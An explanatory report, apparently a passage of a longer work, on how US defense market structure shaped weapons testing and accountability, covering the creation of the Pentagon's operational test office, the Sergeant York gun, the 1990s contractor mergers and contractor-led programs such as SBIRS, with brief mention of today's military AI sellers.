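# How the market structure of defense AI suppliers shapes safety testing and accountability

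## How the Pentagon separated testing from buying and selling, 1962 to 1990

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025) buys its weapons from private companies. A growing share of what it buys contains artificial intelligence, and some of the fastest-growing sellers are companies funded by venture capital. Whether the Pentagon can test their products properly and hold them accountable for faults depends partly on law and partly on market structure, meaning the number and size of buyers and sellers and how easily a new seller can enter or a buyer can switch. Congress wrote the core of the law between 1962 and 1990 with aircraft, missiles and guns in mind. It has amended the law heavily since then, but the law still governs the purchase of military AI.

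### One buyer and few sellers

When the Pentagon buys a fighter aircraft, it can rarely check what other buyers paid or ask a second seller for a quote, as a car buyer can. It is usually the only American customer, few companies have the engineers, factories and security clearances to build one, and no public price exists. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony, and a market with a single buyer and a single seller a bilateral monopoly. In a bilateral monopoly, the two sides bargain over the price, and the outcome depends on what each side knows and what it could do if the talks failed.

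As the only customer, the Pentagon has considerable power before it picks a supplier. It loses much of that power afterward, because the winner has the tooling and the people who understand the design, and a rival would need years and a lot of public money to catch up. This is usually called vendor lock-in, which means depending on a supplier because switching would take too much money or time, or sacrifice too much capability.

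Auditors can detect overcharging by comparing a contractor's price with the commercial price. The Pentagon's inspector general found that Boeing had charged the Air Force $4,000 for a soap dispenser, more than 80 times the commercial price, according to *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Auditors can't make that comparison for a radar that one company makes for one customer, because it has no commercial price.

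A weapon's quality is as hard to judge as its price. A car owner learns within weeks whether the car works, but a missile may sit in storage for years before it is first used in combat, when someone's life depends on it. Tests therefore have to replace the experience that ordinary customers gain through use.

### Developmental and operational testing

Weapons go through two main kinds of test, developmental and operational. Engineers use developmental testing during design to find faults and to check a prototype against the technical specifications in the contract, and the manufacturer often does the work or shares in it. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic conditions so that testers can learn whether it works in combat. Operational testers must use production-line weapons in their final design and maintain them by the procedures that troops will follow,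 according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

An operational test yields two verdicts, and a weapon can pass one and fail the other. A weapon is "effective" if representative troops can accomplish their mission with it against the expected enemy. It is "suitable" if they can keep it in service, which depends on reliability, maintenance, transport and safety.

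The Javelin antitank missile shows why it matters to test weapons with troops. *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), describes an operational test in which soldiers had to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Missiles then failed to leave the launch tube when a gunner pulled the trigger. The cause was a badly designed wiring harness on an external restraining pin, and the Army redesigned it. A test using missiles fresh from the crate might well have missed the fault.

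### Rules on price and competition

Congress dealt with price first, passing the Truth in Negotiations Act in 1962 after revelations that contractors, mostly in the defense industry, were overcharging the government. Under the Act, a contractor negotiating a contract above a set value, originally $100,000, had to hand over its cost and pricing data and certify them as accurate, complete and current. Such data range from labor cost breakdowns to invoices for comparable sales and catalog prices. The Brennan Center notes that the Pentagon can claim a price adjustment if certified data later turn out to be defective.

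The certificate therefore helps the buyer both during negotiations and afterwards, when auditors can compare the data with the company's books. It matters most where competition is lacking. But a company can truthfully certify bloated costs, and an accurate invoice is no evidence that a weapon works. Congress has since raised the threshold and widened the exemptions, especially for products classed as commercial.

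The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 addressed the lack of competition that makes cost data necessary. It requires open competition for government contracts, subject to a list of exceptions. A sole-source contract, which the government awards after considering only one supplier, must fall under one of those exceptions. The two statutes complement each other, since rival bids hold down the price where there is competition and certified cost data partly do so where there isn't. But requiring the government to invite bids doesn't create competition when only one company is able to bid.

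The other difficulty is that competition for a weapon tends to end when the buyer chooses a design. For the Sergeant York, an air-defense gun of the same era, the Army began with five candidate companies, paid two of them to build prototypes, and in 1981 gave the rest of the work to one, Ford Aerospace. The Army had obtained fixed prices for the first three production lots while both finalists were still competing, and GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) attributes the program's stable costs mainly to those prices. The Army would have negotiated the next contract without them, and other weapons had often become much more expensive at that point.

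### The case for a separate examiner

Neither statute dealt with testing, which the armed services largely ran for themselves. Each service had an operational test agency that was independent of its developers and reported to the service chief, according to the first annual report of the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). GAO told Congress in 1983 that the quality of testing had improved since the early 1970s. But advocates of a weapon within the services, and their supporters in the office of the Secretary of Defense, supervised the tests and the results, according to POGO's *Mr. Trump, Don't Forget to Nominate a Tough Operational Testing Director*. GAO testified in *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* that the summary sheets Congress received on major weapons left out test results, conclusions and known weaknesses, and it supported a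 bill to create an independent test director.

The M16 rifle had already jammed often in combat. POGO quoted a Marine who described counts after firefights in which as many as half the rifles had failed. The Marine knew of at least two men who died within ten feet of the enemy with jammed weapons.

Senator William Roth, a Republican sponsor of the bill, described the incentives at a hearing in June 1983. "A project or a weapon system creates a momentum of its own," he said, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019). Roth said the contractor wants to reach production as fast as possible, and so do the officers and civilians in charge, because their names and reputations are at stake. He saw benefits in speed, provided that somebody independent checked what the weapon could do. Senator David Pryor, the Democrat who was the bill's main author, compared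 the Pentagon to a student grading their own exam.

The bill's supporters believed that neither the seller nor the official who wants a program should evaluate it. Even honest testers make dozens of reasonable-looking choices about which trials to count and which failures to excuse, and those with a stake in the result tend to make them in the program's favor. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* records that Congress created the office over vehement objections from Pentagon leaders and the defense industry.

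### What the law gave the test office

Congress set up the operational test office in September 1983 through *Public Law 98-94*. The President appoints the Director, a civilian, with the Senate's consent, and can remove the Director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The Director can see any Pentagon record that the work requires and can send observers to any operational test. For a major program, operational testing can't start until the Director has approved the test plan and its funding in writing.

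The original text had the Director report to the Secretary of Defense "without intervening review or approval." Congress removed that sentence in 1993. A year later it gave the Director the right to communicate views directly to the Secretary and the deputy secretary without any other official's approval, as the amendment notes in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* show. The newer wording protects the Director's access to the Secretary but no longer specifies a reporting line.

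The rules separating testers from buyers have become somewhat stricter. The 1983 law made the Director and staff independent of the officials responsible for research and development, and the 1993 amendment changed this to the officials responsible for acquisition. A 1987 amendment also barred the Pentagon from giving the Director any responsibility for developmental testing other than giving advice. A Director who had helped find and fix a weapon's early faults would have a stake in the result of its final test.

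The office has the most leverage just before mass production. Factories first build a weapon at a low rate, making only enough to supply the operational tests, establish a production base and allow an orderly increase in output. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to give reasons if this first quantity exceeds 10 percent of the planned total. The Pentagon may not decide to go beyond low-rate production until the Director has reported on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat, and the defense committees of Congress have received the report. The committees must get the same text as the Secretary, who may attach comments but can't edit it.

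An unfavorable report doesn't stop production. The Secretary can still go ahead after reading it, and Congress can still fund the program, but the law ensures that both are told what the report found.

In November 1989, Congress added a ban on the contractor's own staff taking part in operational tests, which the 1983 law had lacked. The ban is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. For a major weapon program, no employee of the contractor may be involved in conducting the operational test that must precede full production. A contractor that helped develop the system also may not take any part in setting the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. The ban on staff doesn't apply to the extent that the Pentagon plans for the contractor's employees to help operate, maintain or support the system in combat. This exception is sound because a realistic test should include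 the people who will work on the system in combat. But it also means that the more a weapon depends on its maker's engineers in the field, the more of them may take part in its test.

Under the same section, an assessment based only on computer modeling, simulation or program documents doesn't count as the required test, and the money for testing comes from the budget of the system being tested. A program manager therefore pays for every extra trial the Director demands.

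These duties apply to major programs, which are those above a cost threshold and any others that the Director designates. The office keeps an oversight list of the programs whose testing it supervises, and it cut 99 programs from that list after the Secretary of Defense more than halved its staff in 2025. In 1986 Congress added a related safeguard, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Live Fire Test Legislation*. Before full production, programs must also undergo realistic tests of whether vehicles and aircraft survive being hit and whether munitions destroy their targets.

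### The Sergeant York

The Sergeant York was already in trouble when the office was created, and it became the office's first famous case. The Army started the program in February 1977 to protect troops at the front from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The design put twin 40-millimeter guns, a radar and a computer on an existing tank chassis, and the Army planned to buy 614 for $4.04 billion. Other large Army weapons of the time took nearly 12 years to reach the troops. The Army wanted this one in about six and a half, so it supervised the two competing companies very lightly, scheduled one short test to choose between them, and planned to begin production before development was complete.

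Both prototypes arrived in 1980 less mature than the Army had expected, but it chose Ford's anyway. The May 1981 contract gave the Army those three options to buy at fixed prices, and each came due on a set date regardless of test results. GAO concluded that the good prices became a reason to hurry. When GAO's auditors urged caution, the Pentagon answered that the technical risks didn't justify delay and that keeping to the schedule would save money.

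Meanwhile the tests went badly. A check test that began in November 1981 showed that Ford had not corrected the faults from the first round, but the Army still took up the first production option in May 1982. The Army's test agencies then tried three times to start a reliability test before declaring the prototype unfit for testing. Ford and the Army's project manager later ran some reliability tests themselves, which was exactly the arrangement that Roth and Pryor objected to. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* pointed out in January 1983, eight months before Congress passed the law, that agencies independent of the project manager normally do this work.

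The Army told Congress little of this. Connor (1984), a GAO official, testified to the Senate that the gun fired about 3,600 rounds and covered less than 300 miles in a durability test planned for 15,000 rounds and 4,000 miles. In its summary sheet for Congress, the Army said only that testers had conducted fewer events than planned.

In September 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger held back further production until realistic tests were complete. Time reported that the tests cost $54 million. The new office monitored the tests, which had two parts.

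The first part measured the gun against its contract. It met or exceeded 141 of 163 specifications, which looks respectable, but Army evaluators thought seven of the 22 failures were particularly significant. For example, the subsystem that powered and moved the gun ran for 36 hours between failures instead of the required 260.

The second part, from April to June 1985, put the gun into simulated battle. The Army had set the standard in advance: with the Sergeant York defending them, friendly forces should lose 27 to 36 percent less to air attack than they did with the older Vulcan gun. Testers completed 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each. Several sets of evaluators then worked on the results:

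- The Army's experimentation center doubted that 51 trials were enough. It gave more weight to the 1,200 or more occasions on which the gun could have engaged an aircraft, and judged the weapon ineffective.
- The Army's operational test agency threw out trials in which it considered that the aircraft had posed no threat, which made the sample smaller still. It found that the gun met the mission standard. It also found the gun available for use at most 64 percent of the time, against a requirement of 90, and estimated 33 percent once waits for parts and paperwork counted.
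- The office of the Secretary of the Army, which gave the Army's official position, called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan, with some shortcomings to correct.
- The new operational test office, with the same data, found that the gun did not adequately protect friendly forces and broke down too often to be suitable for combat.

Weinberger accepted the last of these and canceled the program on August 27, 1985. By then the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion and received 64 guns.

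The Army's assessment of the gun became more favorable as it moved up the chain of command. The Pentagon disputed that reading, telling GAO that the experimentation center's report was never meant to be final and that later evaluators had better data. But if the assessment was softened, as it appears to have been, the new office contributed less by discovering the failure, which Army evaluators had also seen, than by reporting it directly to the Secretary without softening it. The formal barrier before full production played no part, because the Army had decided to produce the gun in 1982, before the law existed.

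Ford Aerospace protested that the gun had met the Army's specifications, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. The company had a case on the main point, since Weinberger suggested that the cannons lacked the range to hit Soviet helicopters carrying modern missiles, and complying with the contract would not have changed that. The warranty was unusually generous and covered faults of design as well as workmanship, but it only required the gun to meet the contract's terms under controlled conditions, not to perform well in the operational test. The Army therefore had a strong claim against Ford if the gun missed its specifications, but none if it met them and still proved ineffective in combat. The settlement was also lenient. When the two sides signed it in 1989, the cancellation appeared to have reduced Ford's losses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt.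 York Program* (1989).

The gun's test results were damning, but some of the best-known stories about it are doubtful. Adam (1987), in *The Sergeant York gun*, warned that not all the published reports were necessarily true, and gave as examples the turret that swung toward a stand full of officers and the radar that mistook a latrine fan for a target.

### Delay and cost

The office was still weak after this victory. It had no permanent director until April 1985 and was short of staff for years. In *Weapons Testing* (1988), GAO examined six major weapons that had reached the full-production decision under the office's oversight and found that the operational testing was inadequate to judge them. Every one of the office's reports to Congress that GAO reviewed contained incomplete or inaccurate statements, and the errors consistently made the weapon look better. Legal independence was evidently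 not enough to make the office candid. GAO thought the law was adequate and recommended using it better rather than changing it.

The services and the industry have long made the opposite complaint, that the office demands too much. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel on acquisition law concluded that the office promoted unnecessary oversight, required excessive detail, limited the services' discretion and kept contractors out of tests where the services wanted them. Two years later the House tried to repeal the office's charter, but the office survived. Pryor (1995), in *Operational Test and Evaluation*, told the Senate that repeal would bring back students grading their own exams, and cited former defense secretary Dick Cheney's view that independent testing had saved more lives in the 1991 Gulf War than perhaps any other initiative.

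The complaint has substance. When GAO studied 13 weapons in 1997, service testers repeatedly said that the office insisted on trials that were unnecessary or that they couldn't afford. GAO sided with the office, reasoning that the extra trials reduced the risk of mass-producing something that didn't work. The Air Force, for example, wanted to postpone a mass parachute drop from the C-17 transport aircraft until after the production decision. The office insisted on holding it earlier, and the test confirmed that turbulence behind aircraft in close formation could collapse jumpers' parachutes. Knowing that before committing to full production is valuable, but how many months of delay it justifies depends on how urgently the troops need the weapon, which a count of improved tests doesn't measure.

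The Sergeant York gun undermines the assumption that less testing means earlier delivery. So few people had seen performance data that the Army could not justify its budget request for fiscal year 1981. The program lost that year's money, and the production decision slipped by 18 months. By 1985 the Army expected to field the gun ten years after the program began, instead of the planned six and a half. The F/A-18 fighter also went into production before critical operational tests, and GAO found that the Navy then had to pay for expensive refits to aircraft it had already bought.

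The Army succeeded with a similarly hurried strategy for the Multiple Launch Rocket System, fielding it in just over six years, only four months late. But that weapon was much simpler, with no radar and no moving targets to hit. Its schedule also included an operational test of production models before the full-production decision, whereas the original Sergeant York schedule put that test after the decision.

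Sellers of military AI today include venture-backed firms such as Palantir, whose Maven Smart System helps commanders analyze satellite and drone imagery, and Anduril, which supplies the Navy with autonomous underwater drones. Developers of general-purpose AI models also sell to the military. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded four technology companies contracts worth up to $800 million in total to adapt such models to military use, according to the Brennan Center.

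## The merger wave and its effects on competition and price since 1993

The Army considered five companies for the Sergeant York gun. By 1998, companies that made ten kinds of major weapon had merged or left the market, and only two of the ten, satellites and surface ships, still had five American suppliers. The Pentagon encouraged the mergers and paid part of their cost. Economists have since measured the mergers' effect on competition and, with less success, on cost, but they have hardly measured the effect on testing or safety.

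### Falling budgets and the Last Supper

Defense companies entered the 1990s with far more capacity than the Pentagon could use. The defense budget had grown by 40 percent between 1980 and 1985, and manufacturers had moved into defense work. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) cites a government study of 537 industries. In 1977, 21 of them sent at least a tenth of their output to defense, directly or indirectly, and by 1985, 45 did. Then the Cold War ended, and the budget fell by more than 15 percent between 1991 and 1996.

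Half-empty factories cost both the owner and the buyer money. A missile plant needs much the same guards, managers and heating whether it builds a thousand missiles a year or three hundred, and a contractor that negotiates its prices spreads this overhead across whatever it sells. Officials also feared that trying to sustain too many companies could lead to a collapse, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Left of the Defense Industry*.

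In the fall of 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin invited the heads of 20 to 25 contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, who ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, described the evening in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023). Aspin's deputy, William Perry, put up a chart of 16 categories of equipment that showed how many companies the Pentagon could afford to keep in each. In seven categories the number was one. Officials said they would not choose which companies survived and left that to the executives. The next day Augustine told a reporter that it had been a last supper, and the dinner became known by that name.

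Defense companies consolidated by merging with or buying one another. Testifying to the Senate for GAO in March 1998, Cooper said in *Competitive Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* that fifty defense mergers and acquisitions had taken place in just a few years. Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995. In 1997, Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon bought the defense businesses of Hughes and Texas Instruments.

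Mullins calls it a myth that the dinner started the merger wave, a view common in the industry and repeated in Defense News' *30 Years William Perry Reshaping the Industry* (2016). She argues that defense companies were under the same pressures as other American manufacturers and would have consolidated anyway. The dates support her up to a point. Martin Marietta had agreed to buy General Electric's aerospace division by November 1992, almost a year before Perry showed the chart. The number of aircraft makers had also been falling for decades. In *Competition and Innovation in the U.S. Fixed-Wing Military Aircraft Industry*, Birkler, Bower and colleagues (2003) put the number of prime contractors at 11 in 1960, and GAO counted eight in 1990.

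But GAO counted only three in 1998. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the industry lost three companies in thirty years and then five in eight years. Government policy probably contributed to the faster pace. Augustine recalled that antitrust officials were making the General Electric deal very hard until he told Perry that, if the Pentagon wanted consolidation, its friends in government had better "get with the program." Mullins accepts that the Pentagon's encouragement may have sped up the mergers and prevented some antitrust scrutiny. Budget cuts made a smaller industry almost inevitable, and the Pentagon made it easier for the largest companies to shrink it by merging.

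### Who paid, and who kept the savings

A merger saves money only after the merged company has paid to close plants, move equipment and lay people off. The Pentagon had always paid its share of these restructuring costs when a single company reorganized itself, but it had refused to pay them on contracts transferred in a merger. It saw no reason to pay more for a weapon just because the contract had changed hands.

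John Deutch, the under secretary for acquisition, reversed that practice in a memorandum of July 21, 1993, a few months before the date Augustine gives for the dinner. Companies could now charge restructuring costs to the transferred contracts if the projected savings exceeded the costs. The change applied to flexibly priced contracts, whose final price depends on what the contractor spends. Brookings' *Merger Mania* described it as a secret reinterpretation of the rules, made under pressure from the heads of four contractors, including Augustine. Critics called the payments "payoffs for layoffs." Congress responded in 1994 by requiring a senior official to certify the expected savings, and in 1996 it generally required savings of at least twice the cost.

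The Pentagon paid much less than the critics expected. Brookings reported that Lockheed Martin alone expected to receive at least $1 billion. By the end of 1997 the Pentagon had paid $49.7 million for that merger, and $314.7 million for the seven combinations in GAO's December report on restructuring costs, *Defense Industry* (1998). Most of the money would have been payable under the old practice too. Cooper (1997) told the Senate in *Defense Industry Restructuring* that government auditors attributed only $18 million of the first $179.2 million to Deutch's change.

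The Pentagon weighed these payments against estimated savings of almost $2.5 billion. Some of the savings were real, since the seven combinations eliminated about 18,000 jobs or positions, according to GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998). But company accounts record costs, not savings, so anyone measuring the savings has to estimate what would have happened without the merger. Lockheed Martin credited its merger with removing 1,153 support jobs at one missile and space unit in 1995, though Lockheed had forecast before the merger that the unit would lose 849 people that year. GAO calculated that crediting the merger with losses already forecast might have inflated the savings by $170 million.

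The Pentagon also had to get the savings into the prices it paid, and it was slow to do so. Companies took an average of 21 months after announcing a merger to lower the overhead rates they used to price new work. During those months the Pentagon gave them more than 600 fixed-price contracts or contract changes, worth about $3.9 billion. Its auditors repeatedly advised contracting officers to add a clause that would let them reopen the price once the savings were known, but the officers rarely did. One officer who added the clause to a $48.5 million contract for self-propelled howitzers recovered $1.8 million.

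If several sellers had been competing, the threat of a lower bid would have forced them to pass such savings on to the buyer. In these negotiated contracts, the government had to know about the savings and write the right clause to get them. Even a merger that made a contractor more efficient therefore left the government more dependent on the skill of its own officials. GAO, the Pentagon and the companies were never able to measure precisely how restructuring affected contract prices.

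### How many suppliers remained

By the most quoted count, the merger wave reduced 51 aerospace and defense prime contractors to five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. A prime contractor deals directly with the government for a whole system, and people often call these five "the primes." The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) gives this count and credits it to a 2002 federal commission.

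It exaggerates the change, or at least mixes two kinds of count. The *Final Report* of the Commission on the Future of the United States Aerospace Industry (2002) describes a drop from over 70 suppliers in 1980 to the same five, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the starting point. The Pentagon's own table of companies that still make major weapons lists eleven, including the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls and the truck maker Oshkosh.

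Counts for each type of weapon tell a buyer more, because a company that makes trucks can't bid for a satellite. These are the Pentagon's figures for American contractors:

| Type of weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
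| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |

GAO's April 1998 report on competition, *Defense Industry*, gives the same numbers for 1990 and 1998, except that it counts four missile makers in 1998 because it includes Northrop Grumman. On either count, most of the suppliers disappeared within eight years, and shipbuilding is the main market here where the decline continued at a similar scale afterward. GAO found no change in the number of submarine or ammunition suppliers.

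Between 2012 and 2021, contracts with two or more bidders accounted for 50 to 58 percent of the Pentagon's contract dollars, but for aircraft, ships, land vehicles and major electronics the share has historically been 15 to 40 percent. Mergers are only part of the reason for the lower share. Vendor lock-in also contributes, because upgrades and spare parts often have to come from the original maker.

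### What economic theory predicts

Officials in 1993 were thinking mostly about overhead. Economists would add that even a losing bidder affects the price. Suppose three companies could build a radar for $90 million, $100 million and $120 million. In open bidding, the first wins at a little under $100 million, because the second would take the job for anything above that. If the first two merge, their only rival can't go below $120 million, so the merged company can charge nearly that much. Combining factories might cut its cost to $80 million, but the bidding wouldn't force it to pass on the saving.

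As the sole customer, the government can help hold prices down even when a merger reduces competition. A contractor that overcharges on one sale risks losing the next, and the Pentagon can cancel a program, audit the books or refuse to buy. Theory alone therefore can't show whether a merger in this market raises prices.

Consolidation's effect on innovation is clearer, since a company that expects to win anyway has less reason to spend its own money on a better design. Even some advocates of consolidation shared this concern, warning in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* that the Pentagon would have to keep inventing ways to preserve competition among one or two makers.

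Mergers also make testing less informative when they leave only one design to test. Testers can compare that design with its specifications or with the older weapon it will replace, as they did with the Sergeant York, but neither comparison shows whether another company could have done better. If the only maker says that nobody could achieve a lower failure rate, the Pentagon has few people outside the company to ask whether that is true. Contract databases don't record these missing comparisons, which is one reason research on the mergers has concentrated on bids and costs.

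### What happened to competition and cost

The best of that research is Carril and Duggan's *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (2020). The two economists sorted 4.3 million Pentagon contract actions from 1985 to 2001 into 97 product markets, from guided missiles to housekeeping. The five largest contractors' share of all contract dollars rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000.

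Carril and Duggan used the four big mergers to isolate changes in concentration that were unrelated to which company made the best product in a particular market. Simply comparing concentrated markets with competitive ones would be misleading, because a company may dominate a market by being better than its rivals, and the Pentagon may skip the bidding for the same reason.

Carril and Duggan measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure that adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and ten equal companies score 0.1. When companies with shares *a* and *b* merge and nothing else changes, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², which is 2*ab*, so one merger can affect some markets much more than others. Before their merger, Lockheed had 21.6 percent of the market for guided missiles and Martin Marietta had 4.9 percent,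 which implies an increase of about 0.02. In guns and similar weapons, Martin Marietta had 20.7 percent but Lockheed had only 0.02 percent, so the index should have barely changed. If mergers weaken competition, buying should have changed more in missiles than in guns. Across the 97 markets, Carril and Duggan found that buying did change more where mergers raised the index more.

They estimate that a merger of two companies with 10 percent of the market each raises the share of dollars that the Pentagon awards without competition, or after receiving a single bid, by 6.8 percentage points, compared with an average share of 42 percent. The same merger shifts 5.1 percent of dollars from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts, which on average made up 15 percent of dollars. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the company's costs and adds a fee, so it bears any overrun that the company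 would bear under a fixed-price contract.

The result for competition is stronger than the result for contract type. As a check, Carril and Duggan reran the analysis with randomly invented mergers between large contractors. These produced a result as extreme as the real one about 4 percent of the time for competition and 8 percent for contract type.

Carril and Duggan found no sign that the mergers raised costs, although less competition and more cost-plus contracting would be expected to do so. Spending fell in the markets that the mergers affected most, relative to the others. That is weak evidence by itself, because the data don't show how many items the Pentagon bought, and it may have bought fewer. They therefore also used the cost reports that the Pentagon must send to Congress on major weapon programs, comparing 118 programs whose contractors merged with 76 whose contractors did not.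 After a merger, costs in the first group rose by only 1 to 2 percent relative to the second, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nayantara Hensel had studied the same cost reports in 2010, but she did not use unaffected programs as a comparison, so she could have attributed the effects of other changes in the period to mergers.

Carril and Duggan think the government's buying power is the most likely reason that costs held steady. That is plausible, but their result is only partly reassuring. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 9 percent to a rise of about 13 percent, which would be a great deal of money on a major weapon program. The analysis also measures the effect of mergers on programs that the contractors already had, and rival companies had often helped to set the design and price of those weapons before they disappeared. A price increase would be more likely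 in a program that started with only two possible bidders, and the data stop in 2001, four years after the last big mergers.

Other reviews reached similar conclusions. GAO reported in April 1998 that it had little evidence that the mergers had harmed current programs, but noted that many of them were recent. The Pentagon's 2022 report says that studies have not found a strong correlation between consolidation and program prices. The mergers clearly reduced competition for contracts, but nobody has shown whether they raised prices.

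The evidence has a larger gap on quality. Carril and Duggan point out that a contractor under less competitive pressure might keep its price the same and "cut back on, say, field testing." The government would then pay the same for a worse product, and a study of costs would miss it. As a partial check, they found that markets that became more concentrated had fewer contract changes and terminations, whereas one would expect more if quality had collapsed. But cost-plus contracts can accommodate unexpected problems with less renegotiation, so the shift toward them might explain some of the difference. None of these measures shows how many tests a company skipped, how often a weapon failed or whether anyone was hurt.

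The shift in contract type could increase or reduce testing. A company with a fixed-price contract pays for its own mistakes, so it has reason to build carefully but also to resist extra trials that might reveal an expensive fault. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays for repairs, so the company has less reason to resist extra trials but also loses less if it gets the design wrong. Without data on actual tests, it's hard to say which effect is larger.

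### What merger control can and cannot do

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law against mergers. The Pentagon separately assesses a defense merger and sends the agencies a recommendation. The agencies can go to court to block a deal or require the companies to sell part of the business, or they can accept promises about conduct. In the 1990s they often settled for "firewalls," internal barriers meant to stop one part of a merged company from seeing a competitor's secrets held by another part.

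By 1997 officials had begun to think the mergers had gone far enough. On July 2 Joel Klein, the new head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said the department would do what it took to preserve effective competition. The next day Lockheed Martin announced that it would buy Northrop Grumman for $11 billion. The Justice Department sued to block the deal in March 1998 with the Pentagon's support, and the companies abandoned it in July. Augustine, who had led Lockheed Martin, later complained to WBUR that nobody had told the industry about the new policy.

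Because the deal was blocked, Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin were still separate companies in 2020, two of the three American makers of fixed-wing military aircraft and two of the four makers of satellites. Carril and Duggan found no rise in contracts awarded without competition in the markets that this merger would have concentrated most, unlike in the markets that the approved mergers affected. They meant this as a test of their method, but it also suggests roughly how much competition the lawsuit preserved.

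Lockheed Martin later tried to buy a supplier instead of a direct rival. The supplier, Aerojet Rocketdyne, makes rocket motors for missiles, including those of Lockheed's competitors. Such a merger can let the buyer withhold a vital part from its rivals, charge them more for it or learn their plans from their orders. The Pentagon considers defense especially vulnerable because the department is often a product's only customer. Lockheed dropped the deal in February 2022 after the FTC sued. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, raised concerns about the government's role in such cases and stressed other obstacles to competition, such as the billions of dollars needed to equip a shipyard and the high cost of complying with procurement rules. Those obstacles make it more important to keep existing suppliers, since replacements are unlikely to appear quickly.

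Officials also cannot act on problems they don't know about. In 1996 the Pentagon asked an advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, whether contractors were buying too many of their own suppliers. The board could not measure this because neither industry analysts nor the antitrust agencies tracked it. It concluded that the Pentagon could not recognize a problem among smaller suppliers as it emerged.

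Merger control has a more basic limit: it doesn't apply when a company grows by winning contracts. American antitrust law also doesn't forbid a company to dominate a market by selling a better product. This matters for military AI because, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), Palantir and Anduril have increased their share of defense revenue faster than most comparable contractors. The Pentagon has other ways to preserve competition. In 1998, GAO suggested that it pay for alternative technologies, let different kinds of weapon compete for the same mission, and require designs with standard connections so that it could replace one company's part with another's. All of these require money or effort at the start of a program, when a single supplier with a finished product looks cheapest.

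## When contractors oversaw their own programs, 1994 to 2009

While defense companies were merging, the Pentagon was cutting the staff who supervised them. It expected industry to take over much of the work. In some programs, a contractor helped set the requirements, led the early testing or certified that its own equipment met the contract. Three large programs run this way went badly: a set of missile-warning satellites, the Army's plan to replace most of its combat systems, and a new fleet for the Coast Guard.

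### Why the government stepped back

In the mid-to-late 1990s the Pentagon canceled many of the military specifications that told contractors in detail how to design and build equipment, and encouraged them to use commercial standards and parts. The defense budget was shrinking, and officials thought that commercial companies had cheaper ways of working. Congress also ordered cuts to the acquisition workforce, which includes developmental testers, in the defense authorization acts for each fiscal year from 1996 to 1999. The Pentagon's civilian workforce fell by 38 percent between 1989 and 2002, and many of the lost jobs were in acquisition, according to Pentagon estimates in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007).

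In a study of developmental testing, the Defense Science Board (2008) acknowledged that many of the reforms were beneficial and that officials had sometimes applied military specifications without adapting them to the system they were buying. But the specifications also recorded decades of lessons about how equipment fails. One organization told the board that 80 percent of its technical handbooks had fallen out of date in ten years.

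Two contracting arrangements came out of this period. In one, called total system performance responsibility, the government made one contractor responsible for the performance of a whole system and let it decide most of how to achieve that. Officials spoke of replacing "oversight" with "insight," which in practice meant government staff followed the contractor's work without directing it.

A lead system integrator has a wider job than an ordinary prime contractor, which coordinates the parts of one product. The integrator acts on the government's behalf to coordinate what would otherwise be several separate programs. It helps decide what the government needs, selects companies to build it and judges their work. It is also a contractor that earns a fee and sometimes has its own products to sell.

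The law did little to prevent either arrangement from extending to testing, because the 1989 ban on contractors' employees conducting operational tests didn't cover developmental tests.

### The SBIRS satellites

The Pentagon began the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) in 1996 to replace the satellites that warn of missile launches. Lockheed Martin was the prime contractor for the high-orbit part, SBIRS High, which was to have four satellites, two sensors aboard other satellites and a ground system. The Air Force originally expected to field it between 1999 and 2004 under a development contract worth about $1.8 billion, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2003).

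The Air Force let the contractor do work that the buyer normally does. GAO found that until 2002 the Air Force's program office did not control changes in requirements and left many of the decisions to contractors or lower-level managers. The requirements multiplied, and a joint task force of the Defense Science Board and its Air Force counterpart counted 18 key performance parameters, the requirements that a program manager may not trade away. The task force wrote in *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003) that having more than four or five leaves a manager too little room to solve problems.

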